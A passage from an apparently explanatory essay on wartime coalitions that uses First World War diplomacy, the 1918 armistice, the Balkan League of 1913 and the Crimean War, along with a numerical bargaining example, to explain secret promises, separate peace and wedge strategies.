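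According to newspaper accounts of a secret parliamentary session, cited by Dickinson, President Raymond Poincaré demanded not only Alsace-Lorraine but also the French frontier of 1814 and guarantees on the left bank of the Rhine. Those demands matched an agreement that France and Russia had made in February 1917. If the accounts are right, Karl's offer would not have satisfied France even without Italy.

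According to Austria-Forum, the British War Cabinet wanted to pursue a separate peace with Austria-Hungary because it thought Germany could not hold out against a general peace once its main ally had left. Sonnino announced in advance that he would not discuss a separate peace, and Italy obtained several delays. When the Allied leaders finally met in Paris on 25 and 26 July, they did not discuss the letters. They discussed sending Italy more troops to capture Trieste, which Karl had refused to give up, but the French won support for an offensive in Flanders instead.

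According to Austria-Forum, a later secret British analysis concluded that the government had probably missed a unique opportunity by deferring to Italy. Egedy thinks if France had firmly backed Lloyd George, they could have forced Sonnino to reduce his claims. Much of the evidence for this view comes from Lloyd George's memoirs and an account based on Sixtus's record. Both men had reason to blame others for the failure.

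It is also doubtful that Austria-Hungary would have signed. Karl had told Sixtus that he would not sacrifice his empire to German obstinacy, but Czernin called the alliance with Germany "absolutely indissoluble". Czernin knew about the first letter according to 1914-1918-online, but not according to Austria-Forum. A peace that the emperor wanted and his foreign minister opposed would have been hard to carry out, particularly because Germany controlled so much of the monarchy's food supply.

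That December, Lloyd George sent Jan Smuts, a member of the War Cabinet, to Geneva to meet Count Albert Mensdorff, the former Austrian ambassador in London. Mensdorff said at the outset that a separate peace was out of the question. Smuts still asked what Austria-Hungary would concede to the states that had received Allied promises. Mensdorff did not reject giving Bosnia and Herzegovina to Serbia, but he refused to give Romania anything and said that Vienna did not wish to make concessions to Italy either. Lloyd George concluded that Austria-Hungary would not then make a separate peace, so by that point its alliance with Germany was enough to prevent one, whatever Italy might have accepted.

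### When Russia no longer wanted its prize

A promise can also last longer than the government that asked for it. After the revolution of March 1917, Russia's new Provisional Government split over the Straits. Foreign minister Pavel Milyukov wanted to hold the Allies to the agreement. Alexander Kerensky, who later led the government, wanted a general peace without annexations or indemnities.

Russia's change of mind did not bring such a peace, because the other partners kept their claims. Suppose C in the example will now settle for its war value of 18 but cannot make A and B lower their demands of 35 each. With D's 20, the minimums come to 108.

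Kerensky's government expected an Allied conference to restate the coalition's aims, but the Allies announced that it would not discuss peace terms. Dickinson believes this refusal hastened the Bolshevik seizure of power in November, because Russians would not keep fighting for aims they regarded as imperialist. He may put too much weight on it, since he also says that no government could have kept Russia in the war after its failed offensive that summer. Still, the British and French had offered Russia the Straits to keep it fighting, and by 1917 that offer was helping to discredit the war among Russians.

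In January 1918, Lloyd George declared that the treaties with Russia no longer applied and that Turkey could keep Constantinople. He still wanted to satisfy Italy and Romania. Russia's withdrawal had freed the coalition from one major promise, but the coalition had also lost the Russian army.

### Indignation, fear of punishment and German aims

Some scholars give the secret treaties a smaller part in explaining the failure to make peace. Lanoszka and Hunzeker (2015), in *Rage of Honor*, attribute the Entente's rejection of peace offers in December 1916 to indignation. They summarise the argument in The Monkey Cage's *Why the First World War lasted so long* (2018). Britain was spending three times its revenue and France about five times, and the Entente was losing soldiers faster than it could replace them. Secret talks would have been easy to arrange, and the Entente could have resumed fighting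 if they failed. Lanoszka and Hunzeker therefore see no rational basis for rejecting the offers out of hand.

British leaders believed that Germany's unapologetic attitude to its invasion of Belgium had made punishment a matter of honour. They focused on the good news in bleak military reports and took offence at the German note's haughty tone. They complained that the offer was vague, yet also called its terms unacceptable. They were not waiting for American help. Relations with Washington were getting worse, and they feared that Wilson would use American money to force both sides to negotiate.

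Unlike the promises, this explains why the Entente refused before it had heard any terms. But Lanoszka and Hunzeker probably underestimate the risk of talking. Secret talks with Germany might have led Russia or Italy to suspect betrayal, and Grey had judged that Britain could not do without them.

Indignation at Germany also cannot explain why the British talks with Karl failed, because Lloyd George spoke warmly of Austria and was eager to negotiate. Indignation may better explain Austrian behaviour. Many Austrians regarded Italy as a traitor to its old alliance, and Mensdorff described Italy and Romania in the same terms. This helps to explain why Karl was more willing to support France's claims than Italy's.

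Hein Goemans's *War and Punishment* (2000) looks instead at what happens to leaders who lose. Democratic leaders usually lose only their office, and dictators can often survive a modest defeat through repression. Goemans places imperial Germany and tsarist Russia between the two. Leaders of such regimes risk exile, prison or death whether the defeat is modest or disastrous. Once they expect to lose, they have little reason to accept a small loss, and may gamble on a victory large enough to buy off opposition at home.

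This would explain why bad news does not necessarily make a government more moderate, although the account of war as a learning process predicts that it will. Herwig's evidence is consistent with this explanation. Alfred Hugenberg, a director of the arms manufacturer Krupp, expected soldiers to return with a greater sense of their own power, and advised fellow industrialists to distract the public with hopes of new territory. Walther Rathenau, the head of a large electrical company, warned Ludendorff in July 1917 that only much higher wages would prevent unrest after the war.

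Goemans's argument applies less directly to Britain and France, where ministers mainly risked their offices, but it suggests why Italy might have treated the Treaty of London as a minimum. If Sonnino believed his own warning about revolution, an average gain for Italy would not have compensated him for what he personally risked. The secret promise would then have added to his fear of punishment, since Italians would judge his peace by it.

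The remaining explanation is that Germany wanted too much. According to a history excerpted by WBUR (2012), Bethmann Hollweg's 1914 plans included a customs union under German leadership from the Pyrenees to the Baltic. Russia was to surrender Poland, Ukraine and much of the Baltic coast. The programme German leaders adopted in April 1917 was also expansive. Lanoszka and Hunzeker believe that Germany's offer of December 1916 was sincere, because Germany would not otherwise have risked looking weak. But Germany could have sincerely wanted talks and still demanded terms that its enemies would never accept.

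Some reports suggest greater flexibility. Dickinson repeats reports that in 1917 a German intermediary offered the former French premier Aristide Briand an independent Belgium and Alsace-Lorraine in return for concessions in the east. Those reports also rest on the newspaper accounts of the secret session. German ministers soon said publicly that they would not give up any German land.

A general peace needed Germany's consent, so German aims would probably have prevented one in 1917 even if the Entente had promised no territory. The promise to Italy, not German aims, helps explain why Britain and France failed to explore Karl's offer further that spring, when Lloyd George thought he might get a separate peace with Austria-Hungary. But French reluctance also protected Sonnino from pressure, and Czernin might have refused to sign anyway.

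## Partners whose share changes with time, and the armistice of 1918

The treaties with Italy and Romania fixed what each would receive no matter when the war ended. When partners leave the division open, as they often do, it tends to follow their relative strength when the fighting stops. They can therefore disagree about when to make peace even if they want the same things from the enemy. A partner whose army is still growing gains a larger share by waiting, while one whose army is wearing out loses part of its share. The partner whose share will grow is called the rising partner, and the other is the declining partner.

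In the running example, A and B would split equally whatever D gives up today. Suppose further fighting would leave A so much stronger than B that A could take 80% of the coalition's gains.

| Party | Share if the coalition wins | Expected share | Cost of fighting on | War value | Most it can get from an equal split now |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80 | 48 | 5 | 43 | 35 |
| B | 20 | 12 | 5 | 7 | 35 |
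| D | 0 | 40 | 10 | 30 | |
| Total | 100 | 100 | 20 | 80 | |

D will give up at most 70, so A can get no more than 35 from peace now, and A refuses. Yet the three would save 20 by stopping. If A took 45, B took 15 and D kept 40, all of them would be better off than at war.

Either of two promises would make peace possible, but each again raises a commitment problem between the partners. B could promise A three quarters of the gains from an early peace, but if the war stops while the partners are equally strong, B can break that promise and insist on half. Alternatively, A could promise to take only half even if the war continues. A's war value would then fall back to 25 and it would have no reason to wait, but B cannot hold A to that promise once A has the larger army.

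B can avoid the problem if it can compensate A before the armistice, for example by handing over gold or letting A's troops occupy a disputed province while the fighting continues. This is harder when the partners are competing for influence over the peace conference, because B cannot give A that influence in advance.

A smaller shift in shares is less likely to block peace. If A expects 60% of the gains, it will accept an equal split as long as D gives up at least 62. If A expects two thirds, D must give up the full 70, and if A expects more than that, it will reject any equal split. The result also depends on A's costs. Even if A expected 80%, it would accept 35 if fighting on cost it 13 or more instead of 5. A rising partner therefore blocks peace only when it expects to gain a lot and its costs of fighting on are fairly low.

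### Who is able to stop

A can prolong the war only if peace needs its consent. Suppose B alone can sign for the coalition. If B had expected an equal share of the gains, it would have held out until D gave up 50. Now that B expects only a fifth, it will accept any concession above 14 if it gets half. The war can end early, and D may concede little. A could end up with as little as 7, compared with the 43 it expected from fighting on.

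In many coalitions neither partner can make peace on the other's behalf, but either can stop fighting. Whether B can end the war by stopping depends on how well A could fight alone. Suppose A would have a 0.4 chance of winning the whole stake without B, at a cost of 10. A's war value would be 30. D's would rise to 50 because it would face a weaker opponent, so D would give up no more than 50. A's half of that would be 25, less than its war value, so A would fight on alone.

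If A's chance of winning alone were only 0.2, its war value would be 10 and D's would be 70. D would give up at most 30, but A would now accept half of that. B would receive up to 15, about twice what it expected from fighting on. B's threat to stop can therefore lead both partners to make peace, but on much worse terms than they could have had by staying together. With these costs, the threat works only if A's chance of winning alone is 0.3 or less.

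The same shift in shares can therefore lengthen one war and shorten another. These effects could cancel out across many wars, which would fit Wolford's finding of no overall effect on duration.

A state can also be a rising partner before it has fought. The Soviet Union had not yet entered the war against Japan when its allies promised it gains at Yalta in 1945. The United States was in a similar position in Europe after it declared war on Germany in April 1917, because it needed more than a year to raise a large army and ship it across the Atlantic.

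### Germany asks for an armistice

Morey (2018) describes Germany's offensive in the spring of 1918 as an attempt to defeat Britain and France before the United States could fully deploy, and to reassure Germany's partners that it could still win. The offensive failed, and the Allies began pushing the Germans back that summer. By November about two million American soldiers were in France.

In early October a new German government under Prince Max of Baden asked Wilson for an armistice and for negotiations based on his Fourteen Points, the peace programme he had announced in January. According to McCrae, in *Coalition Strategy and the End of the First World War*, the request shocked Allied leaders, who had expected the war to continue into 1919, when they hoped to win a complete military victory.

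Wolford, in *The Politics of the First World War*, asks why the Entente granted an armistice after calling for total victory for so long. Lloyd George had insisted in 1916 that "the fight must be to the finish — to a knockout", and Wilson had since abandoned his hopes of a peace without victory. Allied generals had begun planning a march on Berlin.

In an article for The Monkey Cage, Wolford argues that Britain and France would have lost influence over the peace by carrying the war into Germany. They already depended on American money, and an invasion would have made them depend more on American ships and soldiers as well. They could not then have denied Washington a larger say in strategy and in the peace treaty, and Wilson wanted a new international order that threatened their empires. In the autumn of 1918, they could still credibly claim that they had done most of the work of getting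 Germany to negotiate, so they had a better chance of keeping their empires and obtaining reparations and conquests than they would have had a year later.

On this account, Britain and France were in B's position. A complete victory might have taken more from Germany, but the two would have had less control over what the coalition did with those gains.

Jan Smuts, whom Lloyd George had sent to Geneva the previous December, made a similar argument to the War Cabinet in late October, warning that if the war went on, Europe would decline and the United States would come to dominate world affairs. His warning shows that a senior member of the British government weighed the shift in power at the time, but not how much the shift mattered to Lloyd George or to Georges Clemenceau, now the French premier.

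Stevenson's *1918 revisited* (2005) uses German, French and British records to explain why Germany asked for an armistice and why the Allies granted it. On the Allied side, he stresses diplomatic tensions between Washington, London and Paris. This supports Wolford's view that relations among the partners helped to end the war, but the tensions do not necessarily mean that all the partners expected American influence to keep growing.

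### Why the rising partner agreed

In the example, B wants to stop, but the war continues because A refuses. General John J. Pershing, who commanded the American army in France, took roughly A's position when he urged the Allies on 30 October to keep fighting until Germany surrendered unconditionally. But Wilson had already been exchanging notes with the Germans for most of the month.

Wilson may have expected to gain less from a longer war than his partners feared he would. If A expects to take 60% after further fighting but B expects A to take 80%, A's war value is 31 and B's is 7. An equal split between A and B now works if D gives up between 62 and 70.

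The partners may even have disagreed about whose share was rising. At the end of October, Wilson warned his envoy in Paris, Colonel Edward House, that too much success for the Allies would make a genuine settlement very difficult. He apparently thought a crushing victory would make Britain and France harder to restrain, while Smuts thought it would leave them at the mercy of the Americans. If A and B each expect only 40% of the gains from fighting on, their war values fall to 19 each, and D can end the war by giving up anything from 38 to 70. The partners' suspicions of each other had made peace talks harder in 1917, but similar suspicions in 1918 could have made all of them readier to stop.

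This would fit Stevenson's description of an unexpected and temporary convergence of perceived interests. The partners could disagree about the future as long as each believed it would do better by stopping now.

In return, Wilson got the Allies to accept the Fourteen Points as the basis for peace. House told their leaders that the United States might consider a separate peace if they rejected the points, and on 4 November they accepted them with two reservations. They reserved the right to decide their own position on freedom of the seas, on which Britain would not give way, and they required Germany to pay for the damage it had done to civilians.

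In the example's terms, the declining partners promised the rising partner more influence over an early peace but only partly kept the promise. Wilson got his League of Nations, but Britain and France obtained large claims to reparations and control of most of Germany's former colonies and of formerly Ottoman Arab lands. Once Germany had disarmed, Wilson could not easily threaten to restart the war to get better terms from his partners.

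The United States would also have struggled to fight on alone. Its army in France depended on French ports and railways, used mostly French artillery, and had crossed the Atlantic largely in British ships. The United States was closer to A with a 0.2 chance of winning alone than to A with a 0.4 chance. Even if Wilson had sided with Pershing, he could hardly have continued the war on the Western Front without British and French cooperation.

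### Other reasons to accept an armistice

Exhaustion also gave Britain and France a reason to stop. In October, Field Marshal Douglas Haig, the British commander, advised offering Germany moderate terms. He thought the French army was worn out, his own was tired and the Americans were not yet ready, while the Germans could still withdraw and defend a shorter line.

A tired partner may want peace even if its share will not shrink. In the original example, if the partners expect equal shares, raising B's cost of fighting from 5 to 15 cuts its war value from 25 to 15. Exhaustion and fear of American power would therefore have led Britain and France to behave in much the same way in October 1918. The two motives are also hard to separate because America's influence was growing partly as Britain and France ran out of men and money. But the plans for 1919 that McCrae describes suggest that Allied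 leaders still thought they could keep fighting.

Fear of revolution probably mattered more near the end. Smuts had warned in October that Bolshevism might spread through an exhausted Europe. On 10 November Sir Henry Wilson, the head of the British army, wrote in his diary that Bolshevism had become a greater danger than Germany. By then the Allies had already agreed on their armistice terms. Herald Scotland reports that the German revolution broke out in early November, after Germany had requested an armistice, so it cannot explain why the Allies entered the talks, though it gave them another reason to finish quickly.

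Germany's political reforms offered a different reason to stop fighting. The Entente had long argued that it could not trust an autocratic Germany to keep the peace. During the October exchange of notes, Germany agreed to democratise and put civilians in charge of the negotiations. Wilson said he trusted these civilians more than he trusted the Kaiser, Hindenburg or Ludendorff. When enemies cannot trust a country because of its rulers, replacing those rulers may allow a settlement without conquest.

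In The Monkey Cage, Wolford calls this an imperfect solution, because Germany might reverse its revolution after the Allies had sent their armies home. Marshal Ferdinand Foch, the Allied supreme commander, later dismissed the Treaty of Versailles as a twenty-year armistice. Wolford thinks fear of growing American influence helped make the risk acceptable.

The way the Kaiser fell gave further reason for doubt. According to Herald Scotland, he abdicated because General Wilhelm Groener, Ludendorff's successor, told him he had lost the army's confidence. The army, the institution the Allies most distrusted, had thus helped to decide who would govern Germany.

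The Allies wanted more than the new government's good intentions. The armistice required Germany to leave Belgium, France and Alsace-Lorraine and to let Allied troops occupy the west bank of the Rhine. Germany also had to surrender its submarines and thousands of guns, while the blockade stayed in place. Foch told House that he would be satisfied if Germany accepted the conditions he wanted, and that nobody would then have the right to shed more blood.

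The best alternative to Wolford's explanation may be that a state in the Allies' position but without partners might also have accepted the armistice. A march on Berlin would have killed many people, and the armistice already made it very hard for Germany to resume the war.

Even when Germany is weak, the partners can still disagree about when to stop fighting. Suppose the coalition's chance of winning rises from 0.6 to 0.9. D's war value falls to zero, so it will give up the whole stake. If A still expects an 80% share after further fighting, its war value is 67, but an equal split gives it only 50. A rising partner can therefore be hardest to satisfy when the enemy is close to collapse, because waiting carries little risk. With a 0.9 chance of winning, A will accept an equal split only if it expects a later share of no more than about 61%.

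Germany's concessions can thus explain why Britain and France stopped fighting, but they do not fully explain why the United States did. Wilson's consent to the armistice makes more sense if he, unlike Pershing, did not expect a longer war to give him much more control over the peace.

### When the victors may fight each other

So far we have assumed that each partner keeps the share it held when the war ended. But a partner may grow stronger after the victory and demand more. *The Problem of Shared Victory* (Wolford 2017) covers war-winning coalitions and the peace that follows.

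Members of such coalitions have often fought each other later. Phillips and Wolford (2021), in *Collective Deterrence in the Shadow of Shifting Power*, count 26 war-winning coalitions since 1815 and find that in 12 of them at least two members later went to war with each other, though not necessarily over the spoils. Prussia and Austria took Schleswig and Holstein from Denmark in 1864 and fought each other two years later, after quarrelling over how to govern the two duchies. Italy and Japan were among the victors of 1918 and fought Britain more than twenty years later, but that war is much harder to blame on a disputed division of spoils.

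Phillips and Wolford use a model to explain why some coalitions are durable and others fragile. In the model, a shift in power between the victors can undermine their commitment to the settlement. But a strong defeated enemy that wants to overturn the settlement can make that commitment more credible, and so prevent a war between the victors that would otherwise be inevitable.

The running example can illustrate both results, with invented numbers for what happens after the war. Suppose A and B have defeated D and hold 50 each. If they fight each other now, each has an even chance of taking everything and loses 10, so fighting is worth 40 to each. Later A will be stronger and would win with probability 0.8. Fighting would then be worth 70 to A, so A would not accept 50, and B can expect to keep 30 at most. If B looks only at the final division, it does better to attack now, when fighting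 is worth 40 to it.

A cannot credibly promise restraint, and the value of war to A will rise by 30, more than the 20 that peace saves. This meets Powell's condition for war.

Now suppose D is still strong enough to win back half the stake if A and B fight, leaving only 50 for the winner. Even with a 0.8 chance of victory, A would value war at 30, less than the 50 it already holds. A has no reason to attack later, so B has no reason to attack first. With these numbers, the equal division is safe as long as D could recover at least a quarter of the stake.

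Phillips and Wolford find a similar pattern in the historical data. Shifting power within a coalition goes with a higher probability of war between its members, but only when the defeated side is not too powerful. This is better evidence than the count of 12 alone because it tests when partners fight, while the count shows only that they do. But with only 26 winning coalitions, a few unusual cases could strongly affect the result. Victors facing a strong enemy may also have stayed together for other reasons, such as a shared ideology.

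Partners can be less willing to finish a war if they expect to fight each other afterward. If A and B expect to fight each other as soon as they defeat D, complete victory is worth only 40 to each, and their war values fall from 25 to 19. If they would divide the gains from an early peace equally, and D would remain strong enough to stop them from fighting over those gains, they would settle once D gave up 38 instead of 50. The weaker partner has a particular reason to stop before the enemy is defeated, because its stronger partner may attack it next.

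Suppose B would give way after the victory instead of fighting, and would let A take 70. A would then expect more than two thirds of the gains from total victory, and it would refuse any equal split that D could offer now. B's readiness to resist A later can therefore make A more willing to end the war with D.

Sparing an enemy that might rearm is dangerous unless the victors can deter it from attacking them. In a separate model of allies facing a common threat, Wolford, Landry and Galambos (2026, *Collective Deterrence*) find that a larger coalition can strengthen or weaken deterrence, depending on how far one great power dominates it. France depended on great-power support after 1918. Wilson and Lloyd George promised in 1919 to defend it against a German attack, but the US Senate never approved the American guarantee, and the British one lapsed as a result.

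### Macedonia in 1913

The Balkan League shows how quickly a victory can break up a coalition. Bulgaria, Serbia, Greece and Montenegro attacked the Ottoman Empire in October 1912. Bulgaria and Serbia had secretly agreed that spring on how to divide Macedonia, the Ottoman territory they both wanted most. Bulgaria would get the south-east if the region did not become autonomous, and the Russian tsar would arbitrate a disputed zone in the north-west. Bulgaria and Greece had made no territorial agreement.

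The fighting divided the territory differently. Bulgaria sent most of its army to Thrace, where it faced the main Ottoman forces on the road to Constantinople. Meanwhile, Serbia occupied much of Macedonia, including land it had conceded to Bulgaria, and Greece occupied the south. Greek troops entered the port of Salonica just ahead of a Bulgarian force. *Speaking with one voice* (Min 2022) compares partners in such a position to hunters who have surrounded a stag and race each other for the best meat.

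The partners then disagreed about whether the old bargain still applied. Serbia had also hoped for a port on the Adriatic, but the great powers, led by Austria-Hungary, insisted on creating an independent Albania there. Serbia wanted more of Macedonia to make up for the loss, and it claimed further compensation for helping Bulgaria besiege Adrianople. Bulgaria held to the treaty and argued that it had done most of the fighting.

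Bulgaria was the declining partner in Macedonia even as it won in Thrace. An armistice had stopped most of the fighting in December, but the war resumed in February 1913, largely over Adrianople, which Bulgaria wanted. While Bulgarian troops fought for the city, Serbia and Greece had time to strengthen their hold on the land they occupied. The Ottomans gave up nearly all their European territory in a peace signed on 30 May. Two days later, Serbia and Greece allied against Bulgaria.

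On the night of 29 June, before the tsar had ruled on the dispute, Bulgaria attacked both of its former partners. Within days, its government tried to halt the offensive. Some Bulgarian leaders may therefore have wanted only a brief attack to improve their position in the talks, and misjudged how Serbia and Greece would respond. Miscalculation probably contributed to the war along with the commitment problem.

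The outbreak of the Second Balkan War fits the finding that partners are more likely to fight when power has shifted between them and the defeated enemy is fairly weak. But the Ottoman Empire was still strong enough to recapture Adrianople in July 1913 while Bulgaria was fighting elsewhere, and Romania, which had stayed out of the first war, invaded Bulgaria from the north. The threat from a defeated enemy can keep the victors at peace with each other only if they take it seriously before they start fighting, and Bulgaria either underestimated the danger or accepted it.

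Bulgaria lost the Second Balkan War within weeks, and the settlement reached at Bucharest in August 1913 left most of Macedonia to Serbia and Greece. In 1915 Germany and Austria-Hungary offered Bulgaria the Serbian part, and Bulgaria joined their coalition.

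## Separate peace: how enemies split coalitions and how partners try to prevent it

Germany and Austria-Hungary won Bulgaria over in 1915 by promising it Serbian territory. Governments make similar offers to states already fighting them. A member of the opposing coalition that accepts makes a separate peace in return for territory, money or an end to its losses, and leaves its partners at war.

In the running example, the three parties could end the war with a general peace that gives A 30, B 30 and D 40. Suppose D instead secretly offers A 33 to leave. If A accepts, B can fight on alone for the remaining 67. B would win with probability 0.3 and lose 8 by fighting, while D would lose only 6 because it would face one army instead of two. B's war value would be 0.3 × 67 − 8, or 12.1, and D's would be 0.7 × 67 − 6, or 40.9.

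| Outcome | A | B | D | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three make a general peace | 30 | 30 | 40 | 100 |
| A leaves for 33 and B fights on | 33 | 12.1 | 40.9 | 86 |
| A leaves for 33 and B then settles | 33 | 19.1 | 47.9 | 100 |
| A and B fight on together | 25 | 25 | 30 | 80 |

Under the separate peace, A gets 3 more and D gets 0.9 more than under the general peace, while B gets 17.9 less. The three together lose 14 because B and D go on fighting, and B loses more than that total because A and D gain.

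Once A has gone, B would have good reason not to fight to the end, because B and D can save the 14 by making peace. The third row of the table shows the result if they share it equally. Even if B kept all 14, it would end with 26.1, less than the 30 it would have had in the general peace. A partner's exit can therefore end a war quickly, but on worse terms for the partners that remain.

An enemy's hope of splitting a coalition can also prolong a war. If no general peace is on offer, A will compare D's bid with its war value of 25, so D might persuade it to leave for 26. D could then expect 45.8 from fighting B alone. If A refuses and the partners fight on together, D can expect only 30. D will prefer this gamble to a certain 40 if it thinks A is more than about 63% likely to accept. A coalition that looks ready to break up may therefore have to fight for longer, even if no partner leaves.

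### Outbidding the enemy and binding the partner

B would lose more from A's departure than A and D would gain, so B can outbid D. D would give A at most about 34.3, because if it had to give more, it would do better in the general peace. If B lets A have 34.3 in that peace and keeps 25.7, A has no reason to leave, and B still gets slightly more than it expects from fighting on. But this counter-offer works only if A believes B will honor it and B knows what D has proposed. Secrecy therefore gives the enemy an advantage. Prince Sixtus insisted on it in 1917, when he kept the Italians from seeing Emperor Karl's letter.

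Partners often promise each other that none of them will make peace alone. Since A could gain at most 4.3 by leaving, the promise will hold if A would lose more than that by breaking it. The loss might come from partners who stop their loans or oppose A's claims after the war, or from voters who regard the exit as a betrayal.

The figure of 4.3 applies when a general peace is available and B would fight on if A left. If D expects B to settle soon afterwards and to share the savings equally, D would offer A up to 44.3, and the penalty for leaving would have to exceed 14.3 to keep A in. If the only alternative for everyone is more war, D would offer as much as 48.6 even if B fought on. A would then gain 23.6 by leaving, so a pledge that is easy to keep when decent terms are within reach may fail when they are not.

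Suspicion weakens a pledge further. D will not give both partners 33, since it would keep only 34 for itself, so a partner that refuses 33 may be left with 12.1 if the other accepts. Suppose A thinks there is an even chance that B will accept any offer A turns down. Staying loyal is then worth about 21 to A, and the penalty for leaving must exceed 12 to stop A from taking 33. Even if both partners want to honour the pledge, either may leave because it expects the other to leave.

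A must also trust D, and this protects the coalition. After defeating B, D might take back everything it gave A. If A would then lose the whole 33, it should prefer the separate deal to a general peace only if it is at least 91% sure that D will keep its word.

### Rewards, threats and the value of the target

A wedge strategy is an enemy's attempt to split a coalition by aiming offers or pressure at one member. In *Preventing Enemy Coalitions*, the political scientist Timothy Crawford (2011) argues that the wedge strategies most likely to have significant effects rely on "selective accommodation", making concessions to one opponent to detach it from another. States can use this method for defence or conquest. Britain tried to win over Italy in the late 1930s so that it would have fewer enemies to deter, and in 1939 Germany made a deal with the Soviet Union to isolate the states that stood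 in its way.

Germany's deal also shows the risk of accepting such an offer. Germany gave the Soviet Union a free hand in eastern Poland and most of the Baltic region, which Britain and France could not have offered without betraying the states they were trying to protect. Less than two years later, Germany invaded the Soviet Union.

At a discussion that CNA (2022), an American research organisation, hosted and summarised, Crawford said that any government considering a wedge strategy should ask how much harder the main enemy would be to influence if the target moved closer to it, and whether the government can outbid that enemy on whatever the target wants most. It should also ask whether it can deliver the reward by itself and reasonably soon.

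The running example shows why the target's weight matters so much. If A's departure cut B's chance of victory to 0.5 instead of 0.3, D would offer A at most 8 to leave if D could have the general peace instead. A would refuse, so the coalition would be safe without any pledge. Crawford also advises governments to consider modest goals. In the example, D needs A only to stop fighting, and A's neutrality should take a smaller concession than its help against B.

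A state trying to split an enemy coalition can be held back by its own allies, Crawford (2022) finds in *The Power to Divide*, based on eight studies of diplomacy around the two world wars. Germany could offer Italy the Trentino in 1915 only if its ally Austria-Hungary agreed to give it up. In 1917, Britain could not easily draw Austria-Hungary away from Germany because Britain's ally Italy wanted Austrian land.

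D could also threaten A. If D concentrated its attacks on A, A's costs would rise and its war value would fall, so D could offer A less. But a threatened state may decide it needs its partners more. CNA's analysts examined six recent attempts by Russia or China to loosen an American ally's ties with the United States, and found only one clear success, Russia's use of arms sales to divide Turkey from the rest of NATO. Rewards generally worked better than coercion, and Chinese pressure on Australia pushed it closer to the United States.

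These six states were not at war, and six cases are too few to settle the matter. Izumikawa replies to Crawford that many historical cases contradict the claim that rewards work better. He agrees that governments usually prefer rewards, but argues that they turn to coercion when they perceive a grave threat. If he is right, coercion may have a poor record partly because governments use it in harder cases.

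A coalition's decision rules affect how many members an enemy has to win over. Crawford points out that NATO decides by unanimity, so a rival can block action by detaching a single member, even a very weak one. A coalition whose members can fight on without each other's permission is less exposed to this. But under a unanimity rule, an enemy that wants a general peace has to satisfy every member.

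### Which members leave

The most direct statistical evidence on wartime exits comes from *Exiting the Coalition* (Weisiger 2016). Earlier research was mostly about why alliances dissolve in peacetime. Weisiger studies when a state abandons its coalition during a war, meaning that it stops fighting while its partners continue. He finds that events on the battlefield heavily influence the decision.

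Weisiger collected data on how many troops each member had on each front and how many soldiers died in battle as the war went on. The troop figures show whether a state was fighting beside its partners or alone, and the deaths show whether the coalition had recently been doing worse. Members were more likely to leave if they were fighting alone, and also if the coalition's recent battles had gone badly.

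Weisiger argues that a state fighting separately from its partners is an attractive target for a wedge strategy. If that state stops fighting, the enemy can move the troops facing it elsewhere. But if two partners hold the same front and one leaves, the enemy still has to face the other. A government may also find it harder to withdraw an army positioned between its partners' units, because the partners would notice the preparations.

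The first of these results probably overstates the effect of a common front. Partners that distrust each other or want different things may choose to fight in different places, and they would be more likely to part wherever they fought. A state far from its partners is also harder for them to help or punish. Statistical controls can account for some of these differences, but not for everything that governments privately thought of each other.

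Recent losses have two opposing effects on whether a coalition holds together. They give members less reason to stay, but an enemy that is winning also has less need to offer any of them concessions to leave. Weisiger's results suggest that the first effect is stronger, which would mean that a coalition is most likely to lose a member when it most needs that member's help.

It is hard to tell from past wars whether formal promises not to make a separate peace work, because partners have most reason to sign them when they already fear that someone will leave. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 5% of members leave secure coalitions and 30% leave shaky ones, and that a pledge lowers the rate in shaky coalitions to 20%. If only the shaky coalitions sign, members with a pledge will leave four times as often as members without one, even though the pledge cut their departure rate by a third.

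Coalition members can also withdraw without any offer from the enemy. Mello (2019), in *Paths towards coalition defection*, studied 51 leaders of the 29 democracies in the American-led coalition in Iraq between 2003 and 2008, and found that 18 of them announced a unilateral withdrawal. Spain's new prime minister, José Luis Rodríguez Zapatero, withdrew the country's troops, as he had promised while campaigning. Poland stayed through several changes of government, and South Korea increased its force until it was the coalition's third largest.

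Earlier studies had blamed such withdrawals on approaching elections or on a change of leader. Mello compares combinations of conditions and concludes that neither factor explains most of the Iraq cases. New leaders withdrew early only if they were from the left and had no election coming up. In many cases, the leader who had sent the troops also withdrew them. These leaders tended to act well before the next election, and Mello thinks they wanted an unpopular war off the political agenda by then. Casualties and the size of a country's commitment mattered more than earlier work had suggested.

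Mello's and Weisiger's explanations are compatible but apply to different kinds of coalition members. Most of the contingents in Iraq were too small to change the outcome, so a government could shed the burden of fighting by leaving and give up little else. When a major partner leaves a large war, everyone's chances of winning change, so the enemy has good reason to encourage the departure.

### How France brought Britain to the peace table in 1856

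A partner whose departure would end the war may be able to end it without leaving. Britain and France went to war with Russia in 1854 to protect the Ottoman Empire. Both renounced territorial gains, and they agreed to discuss any Russian peace proposal together. They still had reason to disagree about when to stop. According to Lambert, in *The Anglo-French Crimean War Coalition, 1854–1856*, France mainly wanted military prestige and a leading place in European diplomacy, while Britain wanted to reduce Russian power around the world and destroy the Russian fleet.

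Neither Britain nor France expected their Crimean War alliance to last. Sir James Graham, the minister in charge of the British navy, called it "unnatural" and planned his strategy so that Britain could keep building battleships to counter France during the war. When partners expect little future cooperation, the fear of losing it does little to keep them together.

The campaign against the Russian naval base at Sevastopol kept Britain and France together for a year. France could not leave without the victory it had come for, and Britain could not take the city without the French army. When the city fell in September 1855, France had what it wanted. Britain, embarrassed by its army's failures, wanted another campaign in which its navy would destroy the fortress of Kronstadt and threaten St Petersburg.

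By then Britain had only 40,000 soldiers in the Crimea, a sixth of the French force. The prime minister, Lord Palmerston, wanted to clear the whole peninsula, but he could not insist on it. In mid-October Napoleon III worked with Austria, which had stayed out of the fighting, to agree on terms for a compromise peace. Austria put the terms to Russia as an ultimatum, and Tsar Alexander II accepted them in January 1856. Lambert writes that the tsar accepted partly because he was confident the French would limit British demands.

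D in the example might have held out in the hope that A would leave. Alexander could see that his enemies disagreed, but waiting was dangerous because the British were preparing to attack his capital and Austria might join them. France's moderation made the terms acceptable to him, and the British preparations gave him a reason to accept them soon. The partners' disagreement probably shortened the war.

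Historians disagree about how much Britain gave up. James, in *Allies in Disarray*, calls it an apparent absurdity that Britain agreed to an armistice in February, within two weeks of settling on plans for a naval attack on Kronstadt that was virtually certain to bring a swift victory. He says Britain obtained almost none of its declared war aims. That seems too harsh, since the peace treaty barred Russia from keeping a fleet in the Black Sea, one of Britain's main concerns. The attack also never took place, so we don't know whether it would have worked.

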